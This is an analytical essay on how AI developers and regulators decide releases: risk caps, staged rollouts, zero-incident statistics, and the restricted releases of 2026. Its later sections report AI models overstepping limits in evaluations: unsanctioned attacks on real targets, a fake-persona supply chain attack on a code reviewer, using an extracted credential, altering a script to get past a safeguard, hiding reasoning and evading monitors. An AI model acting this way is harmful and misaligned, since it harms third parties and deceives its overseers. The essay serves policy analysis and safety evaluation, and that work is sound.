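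Where even rough probabilities are missing, Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. A simple version measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each future, then favors the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If *k* could be 1 or 10, open release falls short by at most 30 units, vetted access by 35 and the reduced model by 44, so the method favors open release. If *k* could also be 100, the largest shortfalls are 930 for open release, 70 for vetted access and 44 for the reduced model, so it favors the reduced model. The method needs no probabilities, but whoever chooses the futures strongly influences the answer.

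Critics can object that the sequential test lets developers manipulate words instead of numbers. A developer that can't disguise an inherent risk of 1,000 can still describe the need so that only open release meets it. Defenders can reply that outsiders can dispute a description, as the inspector did at Feniton, much more easily than a filter's failure rate, which they usually can't measure. But the test still needs an independent reviewer to settle the wording.

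The search for alternatives also takes time. If it took three months and nothing could be released meanwhile, the delay would eliminate a quarter of a year's net benefit from open release, or 22.5 units. That is a large loss for a procedure that may end in approving open release anyway. The developer could recover 11.5 units by releasing the reduced model during the search, leaving a loss of 11. It could also begin the search while still training the model. Neither remedy helps if the reduced model doesn't exist yet and would take months to build and test, and in that case the reduced model may not be a reasonable alternative.

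### Combining the tests

Several existing rules mix these approaches. England's flood policy combines a search for alternatives, a cap on risk and a balancing test. Meta's 2025 framework caps critical risk and then applies a balancing test, with no search for alternatives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which Meta presents its approach as a way to prevent catastrophes without "unduly hindering" models that don't threaten them.

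A fuller hybrid would apply a hard cap, then look for alternatives that sacrifice little, and only then balance. The cap should not rely on the developer's claims about its safeguards, or it would add little. Suppose the decision-maker assumes that every safeguard leaks ten times as much as claimed and refuses any option that would then cause more than 60 units of harm. Open release would cause 100 units and fails the cap. Vetted access, at 50, and the reduced model, at 20, pass.

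In the next step, a lower-risk option might displace a riskier one if it had no more than a quarter of the riskier one's inherent risk and at least 80% of its benefit. The reduced model has a fifth of the inherent risk of vetted access and 83% of its benefit, so it displaces vetted access and goes ahead. If the rule required 90% of the benefit, both options would reach the last step, where vetted access would win by 55 to 46.

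This arrangement uses the sequential order only where its advantages probably outweigh its drawbacks. The cap deals with harm too large to trade against benefits. The pessimistic assumption about leakage reduces what anyone can gain from overly favorable estimates, and the 80% rule prevents the search for alternatives from sacrificing a large benefit to avoid a small risk. Without the cap, open release would also have passed the second step, because neither alternative offers 80% of its benefit, and it would have won the balancing test.

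The hybrid's weakness is that somebody has to choose the cap, the assumed leakage and the percentage. A developer could choose values that favor the model it already wanted to release, so a regulator or an independent reviewer should set them first. Fixed numbers also let a small difference change the verdict. A reduced model would determine the outcome of the second step if it had 80% of the benefit, but would be disregarded if it had 79%.

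Koessler and colleagues suggest a less rigid response to exceeding a limit than automatic refusal. The company could be required to commission more tests, perhaps by outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. In the example, a regulator might still approve open release if the developer could show that it would detect a serious leak within days and that the harm done by then could be repaired.

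## What can one stage of a release show about the next?

A developer that expects to notice a serious leak within days can start with a few users, watch them, and then add more. A small first stage can limit the harm if the developer has misjudged the model, give the developer a chance to learn, and leave it free to stop, but it doesn't always do all three. For example, a stage can pass without harm and teach the developer almost nothing about what will happen with a thousand times as many users.

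### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known early staged release was of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. It released three larger versions over the next nine months.

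| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people produce fake news, impersonations and spam |
| May | 355 million | More risk of misuse than the first version, but many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles |
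| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers. Cornell University studied how convincing the model's text was, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. These partners tested versions that the public did not yet have, so their results were directly relevant to the next release decision. OpenAI learned less from ordinary use of the smaller versions, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

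OpenAI based its decision to release the full model partly on a comparison with the previous release. On a ten-point scale, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish. That is reasonable if the 774-million version already gave propagandists most of what they wanted. But several small increases can add up to a large one, and a reviewer who compares each stage only with the one before will not see the total.

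OpenAI had also not fixed in advance what would make it stop. In August, it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but did not say how much of either it would take. It also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said this was not good enough to use the detector alone, but published the model anyway. Requiring 99.9% accuracy for release would have kept the model private.

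There was a case for going ahead, since more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models that autumn. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered the staged approach a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The lack of known misuse can't settle that argument, because it would be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one that OpenAI had handled well.

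OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a larger model that anyone could download. It could withhold the next model but could not take back those it had already released. In most later staged releases, including OpenAI's own sequence of research, staff use and outside use, the developer hosts the model and gives more people access at each stage. The developer can therefore withdraw the model as well as stop expanding access.

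### The step-by-step rule for modified crops

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies a more formal version of this idea to genetically modified organisms, such as crops with an added gene for resisting weedkiller. Its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones shows that they can. Before anyone sells a modified crop, it must pass field tests in ecosystems that it could affect. The preamble's reason is that living things can reproduce and cross borders, so the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. The same reason applies to published model weights.

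According to *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (von Kries and Winter, 2011), an applicant may skip a test on the grounds that an earlier step caused no harm only if that step tested for the harm in question. A general statement that nobody noticed any adverse effects is not enough, because perhaps nobody looked properly. A field trial that measured the spread of pollen, for example, might show nothing about harm to bees. The authority also cannot postpone a test until the monitoring after approval if the applicant could have done it earlier.

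They also found a gap in the law, which does not require the applicant at any step to gather the knowledge needed for the next decision. The authority can ask for it later, but by then the field trial is over. An AI developer can easily make the same mistake by giving a model to a hundred trusted companies for two months and only then asking what their use shows about use by the general public.

Staged trials do not guarantee caution by themselves. China has required three sizes of field trial for modified crops, with a report on each before the next, but von Kries and Winter considered China's approval standard vague and less precautionary than Europe's. They also suggest that authorities should accept residual risk only if a benefit balances it, and they count scientific progress as the benefit at the trial stage. On that view, a trial's risk is hard to justify if nobody learns anything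 from it.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a first stage has *n* sessions and no harmful incidents. If every session has the same independent chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing no incidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for medical trials. When *n* is large, it is close to 3/*n*, the bound used earlier for red-team tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

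After 100,000 sessions without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 100,000. If the next stage has 100 million sessions, a rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 incidents.

| Sessions in the next stage | Incidents that 100,000 clean sessions cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 |
| 1 million | 30 |
| 10 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3,000 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a rate far below the bound would still be bad, and the first stage would be quite likely to miss it. At 10 incidents per million sessions, the first stage would have a 37% chance of recording no incidents, and the next stage would have about 1,000.

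If the developer first expanded to an intermediate stage of 1 million sessions, it should expect about 10 incidents at that rate, and at least one would almost certainly occur. If it detected the incidents and stopped there, it would avoid nearly all of the 1,000.

The same arithmetic limits how fast a release can expand. If the decision-maker will not accept a bound above *L* incidents in the next stage, that stage can have at most *nL*/3 sessions. With a limit of 3, each stage can have at most as many sessions as all the incident-free sessions so far. With a limit of 30, it can have ten times as many, so a developer starting from 100,000 sessions could add 1 million, then 11 million, then 121 million.

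This problem is severe for makers of self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill at most about one person per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Strigini concludes that operating experience alone can't establish safety over a much longer future. The developer must also use what it knew before the cars started driving, and even then may find it very hard to establish that they are safe.

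*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a new system's use in steps that keep the risk of accidents acceptable, using safe operation so far to justify each increase. Each step then requires showing only that the system is safe enough for the coming period, which takes far less evidence than showing that it is safe for its whole life.

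### Why 3,000 may be too low

The calculation assumes that the next stage will be like the last one, only larger. For an AI model, the most important difference between stages is usually who the users are. Suppose that 100,000 sessions by vetted users included one attempt at misuse, which failed. For the chance that an attempt succeeds, *n* is 1, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%. If the general public then makes 10,000 attempts in 100 million sessions, 9,500 successes would be consistent with that bound. The vetted users' other 99,999 sessions may be useful as evidence that honest customers don't cause harm by accident, but they don't show how often attempts at misuse succeed.

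The choice of early users can also bias the feedback a developer gets, since the developer has some reason to choose its friendliest customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outside auditors examine a model during its staged release, but notes that they may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could choose people likely to find problems.

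A record without incidents is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a developer's monitoring detects half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 6,000, and if it detects a tenth, the bound is 30,000. The length of monitoring matters because some harms appear late. A person who got help with a pathogen in the first week of a two-month stage might not use it for a year.

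The sessions may also not be independent. Suppose 500 vetted users each ran 200 sessions of much the same work. If the model is safe in one of a user's sessions, it is probably safe in the other 199, so the stage is closer to 500 tests than to 100,000. The bound then becomes 0.6% of users. If the next stage has 500,000 users with 200 sessions each, 3,000 of them could run into harm repeatedly, for a total of up to 600,000 incidents. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more conservative calculations for software whose test results may depend on each other.

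A first stage without incidents adds very little evidence about very rare and severe harms. A disaster that happens once in 10 million sessions has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100,000, but the developer should expect about ten in the next 100 million. Smaller steps would not solve this, because even one occurrence may be intolerable. For such harms, the evidence has to come from deliberate tests, such as having red-teamers attack the model with its safeguards off.

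The model may also change between stages. If a developer tests a model as a chatbot, then gives it a browser and a bank account when it opens access to the public, the earlier sessions may provide little evidence about the new product.

Safety evidence keeps some value after conditions change, but it can lose most of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much credit a self-driving car should get in summer for driving safely in winter. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous, because 9% of summer situations are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. Even so, 1,000 safe situations in winter can replace only about 120 in summer. More winter driving would eventually stop helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

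The method is also easier to apply in that example than in most AI releases. The car stays the same and its new conditions are probably easier, but a wider AI release usually brings more determined attackers and often a modified model. The assumption that the next stage is no worse than the last would then be false, and a developer could not use this method to count its earlier record as evidence about the next stage.

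### What is it worth to be able to stop?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage, even for someone who is indifferent to risk, because it removes the chance to act on what they learn later.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous in some way its tests have missed. Publishing its weights would bring 100 units of benefit if it is safe and 500 units of net harm if it isn't. On average, publishing today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 units, so it would pass a balancing test applied only to today's choice. Now suppose that waiting six months would reduce the benefit of publishing a safe model from 100 units to 80 but would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 units.

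The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the developer learns nothing in six months and then publishes anyway, waiting is worth 22 units, less than publishing at once. In this example, the delay is worthwhile only if it has at least a 36% chance of revealing a danger that exists.

A release that the developer can withdraw may be better than either. Suppose the developer offers the model from its own servers with the same benefits, and six months of use would reveal any danger after 50 units of harm. The expected value of this release is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 units. The developer can then use what it has learned to decide whether to publish the weights.

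The economists Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani have modelled approval as a process in which people learn both before and after the decision. A firm first runs costly experiments. After approval, people keep learning from the product's use and can withdraw it if the evidence is bad enough. The economists compare three ways to control the firm: requiring authorisation, ordering withdrawal, and making the firm liable for harm.

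These controls are not interchangeable. With the numbers above, publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 6, whereas a hosted release that the developer can withdraw is worthwhile up to 2 in 3. A regulator should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before allowing the weights to be published. Liability might make the developer apply the same standard, but only if the developer can pay for the harm. A developer that receives all 100 units of benefit but has assets covering only 100 of the 500 units of harm will want to publish whenever the chance of danger is below 1 in 2.

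### Limits on the speed of expansion

A regulator that approves a release in steps must also deal with a developer that probably knows more about the model and has more to gain from rapid growth. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns about a risky technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. In their model, the firm can't reverse an expansion, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to others.

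They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's size at each date that the regulator adjusts as it learns more. The firm pays nothing extra for growing up to the cap but may not exceed it. The cap guards against expanding too quickly. If the firm stays below it, perhaps because of private doubts, its restraint also serves society, so the regulator needn't push it to grow faster. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experiments.

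Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of all the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon partway through. By contrast, a regulator that threatened to ban a model forever after one incident might well prefer to lift the ban once the developer had fixed the fault, and the developer would expect it to.

A developer should set a minimum length for each stage as well as a minimum number of uses, because some side effects become visible only with time. A million sessions give the same *n* whether they take one day or three months, but attackers need time to find weaknesses and tell each other about them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months.

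The theory doesn't determine whether the first cap should be a thousand users or a million, because that depends on the regulator's own estimates of harm and benefit. Its assumption that growth is irreversible fits published weights much better than a hosted model, for which it may be too strict. Even with a hosted model, though, withdrawing it gets harder as hospitals and businesses come to depend on the service.

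### Deciding at the gate

The decision to approve each stage should start from an estimate of that stage's residual risk, based on its own number of users, attackers, tools and safeguards. The previous stage's record is one piece of evidence for that estimate. In the earlier example of layered safeguards, opening a vetted service to the public raised the expected number of successful attacks from 1.2 to about 30 a year. With a limit of 10 a year, only the vetted service passes, but someone who looked only at its good record would have approved the public one too.

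The developer can make the record more useful by planning each stage to inform the next decision. If it wants to know whether members of the public could get past its filter, it can hire red-teamers to use ordinary accounts during the vetted stage. Suppose they make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. The upper bound on an attempt's chance of success then falls from 95% to 0.1%. If the red-teamers are as skilled as the people they imitate, the 10,000 attempts expected from the public could produce at most about 10 successes.

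Before the stage starts, while nobody knows the results, the decision-maker should also set the conditions for stopping. These might include a confirmed severe incident, a publicly known way to bypass the filter, a monitoring failure, or signs that somebody has stolen the weights. Each condition needs a deadline for action and a person with the authority to act. Some conditions should only pause the expansion, while others should remove existing users' access.

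The length of the stage should also be set in advance. Suppose the true rate is 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions. A stage of 100,000 sessions then has only a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that it has no incidents. A developer that makes a small repair and restarts the count after each bad stage has a 40% chance of at least one clean stage in ten attempts, even if the repairs do nothing. Reviewers should therefore see every stage, including any the developer stopped early. A real repair can justify a new count, but the developer has to show that it fixed the cause.

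Even a few severe incidents are informative. A single incident in 100,000 sessions would raise the upper bound on incidents in the next 100 million sessions from 3,000 to about 4,700, and the best single estimate from 0 to 1,000. The developer might treat one spam email as expected, but it should stop the expansion after one serious attack on a hospital until somebody has explained the attack.

A regulator could run these gates itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes "release gate regulation", in which the authorities use independent tests to decide whether to allow a deployment. They would judge the model together with its safeguards. If the evidence fell short, they could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. An approval could also expire. The EU directive on modified organisms calls for a first approval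 to last a fixed period, and allows the authority to revise all the approval's conditions on renewal.

Publishing a model's weights needs its own decision, however well the hosted stages have gone. Stop conditions no longer work once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the model. The hosted stages also tested the model with safeguards that users of the published weights may be able to remove. If a filter has been stopping 95% of the harm, a bound of 3,000 incidents with the filter corresponds to 60,000 without it. The decision-maker should give no credit to any safeguard that a user can switch off, and should ask for evidence strong enough to justify a release that lasts indefinitely.

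A developer can also reach this last step without choosing to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a hosted model should therefore test how well it protects the weights before giving any users access.

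## How did the restricted releases of 2026 treat the remaining risk?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a new model, or its most dangerous functions, from most customers at first. Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly worried about hacking, because their models could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) and write exploits (code that uses such flaws to break in). The companies mostly didn't say which kind of approval rule they were applying, so readers have to infer it from the safeguards they counted, the users they admitted first and what they did next.

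### Mythos Preview and its invited users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without putting it on general sale. The company claimed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). The model had already found thousands of zero-days.

The first users were the members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a scheme for securing critical software. Eleven outside partners joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software, offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

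This looks like the result of a sequential test. Anthropic described a need (securing critical software) that a closed list of defenders could meet, and chose the closed list over a general release with far more inherent risk. But a threshold test could have produced the same decision. If Anthropic had no safeguards good enough for the general public, a general release would have failed that test on residual risk, and the closed list might have been the only option left.

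The two explanations differ on whether Anthropic would have kept the list closed even with an excellent filter. Its later conduct suggests it would not have. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September Anthropic was selling newer models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, while keeping their most cyber-capable configurations behind a separate access tier. Once it could restrict the dangerous functions separately, it seems to have seen less need to restrict the whole model.

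Anthropic disclosed more about the danger than about what would end the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, but announced no plans for a commercial release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards and different users. Fable 5 then went out of service for about 18 days. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the US government's role has changed since June from pulling plugs to picking winners. This is consistent with official involvement in the suspension, but a passing remark can't establish who stopped Fable 5 or why. The reason matters for judging the decision, because Anthropic could have repaired a failed filter and carried on, but a newly discovered ability would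 have meant estimating the inherent risk again.

Mythos 5's behaviour shows a gap in any rule that relies on choosing users carefully, because the model itself can take unsanctioned action. Over the summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse classifiers disabled, took the other two.

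A government testing body is about as trustworthy as users get, so vetting would have stopped none of the 19. The earlier estimate, that a closed list would still let through 8 attackers a year, covers only people who misuse the model. For a model that can break into systems by itself, the estimate should also include harm that nobody asked for.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

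By 1 September OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical. The strongest evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run code on the computer itself. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found a way to gain greater privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

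The security firm Irregular, an outside tester, reported less extreme results. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower grade, but it did not do so.

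It then had to show that its safeguards covered harm from both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. It counted four safeguards against malicious users: the model's refusals, classifiers that block dangerous answers, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and limits on who could use the strongest functions.

With the outer classifiers off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to trick models into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had the prompts written to defeat its earlier models. However, half of them came from an automated attacker that played no part in Astra's training.

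OpenAI also had four private firms attack the model and its safeguards together. The firms could see which layer had blocked them, which ordinary attackers cannot do, but none found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and it added protections against them. It expects that some general-purpose tricks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

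For biological risks, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail together. This is the right sort of precaution, but it doesn't show how often both still fail on the same request.

The case for the second route was weaker, and OpenAI itself published much of the evidence against it. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to (*Safety overview*, 2026). The monitors also run alongside the model, so harm can happen before they intervene. For some API requests, they can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, so how much credit the monitoring deserves depends partly on which interface a customer uses.

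OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is a threshold test in which OpenAI gave the safeguards full credit but did not state the limit.

### What different users could do with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The restricted stage was too short to show how attackers would adapt.

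The restriction on functions had more effect. Most users could have the model check code for security flaws but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend some of these to more users through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for the tier, and individuals can verify their identity to seek access.

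OpenAI's tests of the two tiers give an unusually clear measure of what the safeguards cost legitimate users:

| Defensive task | Astra, standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Defenders write exploits of this kind to decide which flaws to repair first. Standard access therefore blocks nearly all of this useful work to stop attackers from writing the same kind of exploit. OpenAI's stated test does not count this loss to defenders.

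OpenAI planned to widen access by adding "more precise safeguards", with stronger verification and accountability. The plan doesn't give outsiders a way to tell whether the condition for the next step has been met.

The public case for releasing Astra also relied on how well the company had protected it, not on the lack of an adequate, less dangerous alternative. OpenAI released such an alternative 19 days later, on 22 September. It treated this cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, as High rather than Critical for cyberattacks. On a test of health questions for professionals, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.8 and Astra 64.7. Benchmark scores don't directly measure benefit, but a sequential test would at least have raised the question of whether a hospital could wait 19 days for the less dangerous model.

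GPT-6 Sol, the less dangerous option, was also easier to trick, like the older model in the earlier example. It refused 79.8% of the cyber requests, compared with 91.5% for Astra on the same requests.

### An attack in 29.2% of runs

Before Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would carry out supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI ran the tests in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

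Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that, after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, Astra proposed attacking targets outside the test. Astra then studied a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code. It won the reviewer's trust with harmless contributions and posted supportive comments under other false names until the reviewer accepted the code.

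AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

The test measured the model's behaviour with one safeguard missing but with its own training against unauthorised action still in place. The result is therefore neither the inherent risk nor the residual risk of the product that OpenAI sells. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, the rate would fall to about 1.5% of runs. But tests with human attackers can't supply that percentage, because the classifiers might do better or worse against a model acting on its own. The rate also applies to a situation that AISI constructed, and the test didn't measure how often customers put the model in a similar one.

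AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra might have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. That could make the figure too high or too low. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The test's automated replies make its result even harder to apply elsewhere. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test is probably a better guide to unattended use than to supervised use, because a person watching the screen could have refused, while an unattended agent might get no answer at all. On 29 September, the day after AISI published, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the model.

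The result also conflicts with one of OpenAI's own results. OpenAI had given both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both organisations ran their tests with production safeguards switched off or unable to intervene, so the classifiers don't explain why the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI designed its test around the Hugging Face incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct more thoroughly than other kinds. On 9 September OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

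OpenAI also simulated 54,218 routine coding tasks and recorded 34 serious flags for Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists some of Astra's, which included reading Slack messages with a credential it had extracted and altering a script to get past a production safeguard. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but not that it will reliably stay within its instructions everywhere. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and rejects any general conclusion about alignment drawn from ordinary tasks. The flags seem useful for estimating how often ordinary tasks go wrong, but nearly useless for estimating what Astra would do in the situation AISI built.

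### What followed Astra

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to doubts about whether current protections would be enough for future models. The two explanations are compatible because OpenAI counts a model's alignment as one of its safeguards. A less aligned model therefore leaves more remaining risk, even if the classifiers are as good as before.

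GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale in mid-November. The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed whatever was wrong with 6.1. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

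The models again had their safeguards off, and other test conditions also helped them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them. AISI points out, in remarks quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards, gain a first foothold, and avoid or outrun the defenders.

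OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version of 6.2, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and required extra vetting for wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). This is a fair answer about the residual risk, but the test also concerned GPT-6 Astra, which customers had been using since September. It suggests that the model's inherent risk was higher than Irregular's results had implied. OpenAI had already given Astra its highest grade, so no higher grade was left to trigger a new review. Evidence like this should still be grounds for reopening the approval.

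Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and initially restricted access to it. Futurum Group reports that Google was already limiting the most cyber-capable configuration of a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to a separate tier. Argon's restriction could have come from any of the three rules. Identifying which one would require Google's estimate of the risk without safeguards and its reason for thinking that a small group of users was enough.

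### The case against restricted access

Restricting access delays defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI conceded that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Meanwhile, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Organisations outside the privileged tier have to do that without Astra's most powerful cyber tools.

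For widely used software, the loss is smaller than it looks, because everyone who installs the update benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw. The delay mainly affects organisations with their own software, such as a hospital with a records system that nobody else uses.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* raises another complaint, that a company is choosing, with government help, who may use such a powerful tool. It points out that US officials were among Astra's first testers and helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Officials also disagreed in public about whom to trust. In early September the commerce secretary said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later a Pentagon official repeated that the company was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had been given that label after refusing to let its models be used for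 autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An access list that depends on official trust could therefore change for reasons unrelated to safety.

Handing the whole decision to the state might make this worse. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over too broad a technology. He would prefer private organisations to inspect developers and check whether their claims about safeguards are true. These inspectors could also review who gets access and why, which tests of the model can't cover.

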